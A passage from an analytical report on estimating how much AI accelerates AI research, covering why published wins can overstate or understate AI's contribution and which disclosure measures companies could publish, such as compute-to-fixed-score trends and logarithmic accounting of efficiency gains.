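This explanation fits the cases best because it accounts for both the strong results on kernels and the lack of published discoveries about training methods. But it doesn't show that AI is bad at the rest of research. Claude's agents designed their own experiments on supervising a stronger model, though they had a clear score to work toward. Whether AI can make discoveries without such a score is still mostly unknown outside the companies.

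### Errors in both directions

A published win overstates AI's contribution if people would soon have found the same improvement. Suppose an AI system cuts training costs by 20%, and engineers would have made the same cut six months later. The company saves a fifth of its training compute for those six months, which is valuable, but it doesn't stay 74 days ahead permanently.

Companies also publish mainly their successes. If Google tried AlphaEvolve on 50 parts of its software and reported only the best four results, readers would greatly overestimate its typical result. They also wouldn't know what resources the other 46 searches used. Davis asked Google for this kind of information in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that most evidence of AI's role in research comes from people at the leading labs, who have an incentive to emphasize that role.

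Chan and colleagues point out that a company might instead understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention. Secrecy also leads to underreporting. And much of AI's help goes unmentioned because it is spread too thinly for anyone to claim credit for it, or because researchers take it for granted.

These errors don't cancel out, because overstated claims can inflate the estimate of AI's contribution by no more than the total published savings, while the help left out could be any size. If the published savings in training language models are worth a week in total, removing every doubtful claim lowers the estimate by at most a week. The unpublished and untraceable help could be worth months. So doubts about a particular win matter a great deal for judging what an AI system can do, but they hardly affect estimates of how much faster AI is making research overall.

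### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. Six would be the most useful for estimating how much of the total acceleration the traceable wins leave out.

| Measure | What it would help to settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | The value of *g*, and whether it is rising | Doesn't separate AI's help from human ideas or better data |
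| Share of computing used by AI agents inside the company | How much research work AI is doing | Shows effort, not results |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have handed to AI | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing labor | Also rises when training runs get larger |
| Staff surveys by team and type of task | Where everyday help is greatest | People judge their own speed-up badly |
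| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | How much each contributes to a task | Slow and expensive, and the choice of tasks affects the result |

Outsiders would probably learn the most from the first of these. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove 24%. Chan and colleagues think companies could calculate a rough figure from tests and training runs they already have. They consider disclosing it only slightly to moderately sensitive, and less so if companies report a single average for the industry.

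Two of the measures work better together. A company's agents may use more computing because the whole company is growing, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' computing with the computing used to serve customers. If the agents' computing grows much faster, and researchers also spend less time writing code and more time checking what AI wrote, automation is the likely reason.

Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its research and development into 378 types of task, weighted each type by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. But Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude leads in the tasks that matter most for progress.

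Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey of managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The answers would help show how much AI's faster work can add to progress while chips stay scarce.

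To measure AI's share of technical advances, a company would need to record every efficiency gain it puts into use, including those people found without AI. For each gain, it would note the baseline, the saving, the source of the idea, and when engineers would probably have found it. Because the savings multiply, the company should add them on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency tripled in a year and the gains credited to AI combined to a factor of 1.2, AI's traceable share would be ln(1.2)/ln(3), or 17%. On the same scale, the tiling rule accounts for 0.9% of a year's progress.

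Outside auditors could then check a random sample of the entries, including some that the company credited entirely to people. If the company also measured its total acceleration, the auditors could subtract the part due to traceable wins, extra chips and new staff. The remainder would be a rough estimate of everything else AI does for research, though it would also include any errors in the other figures.
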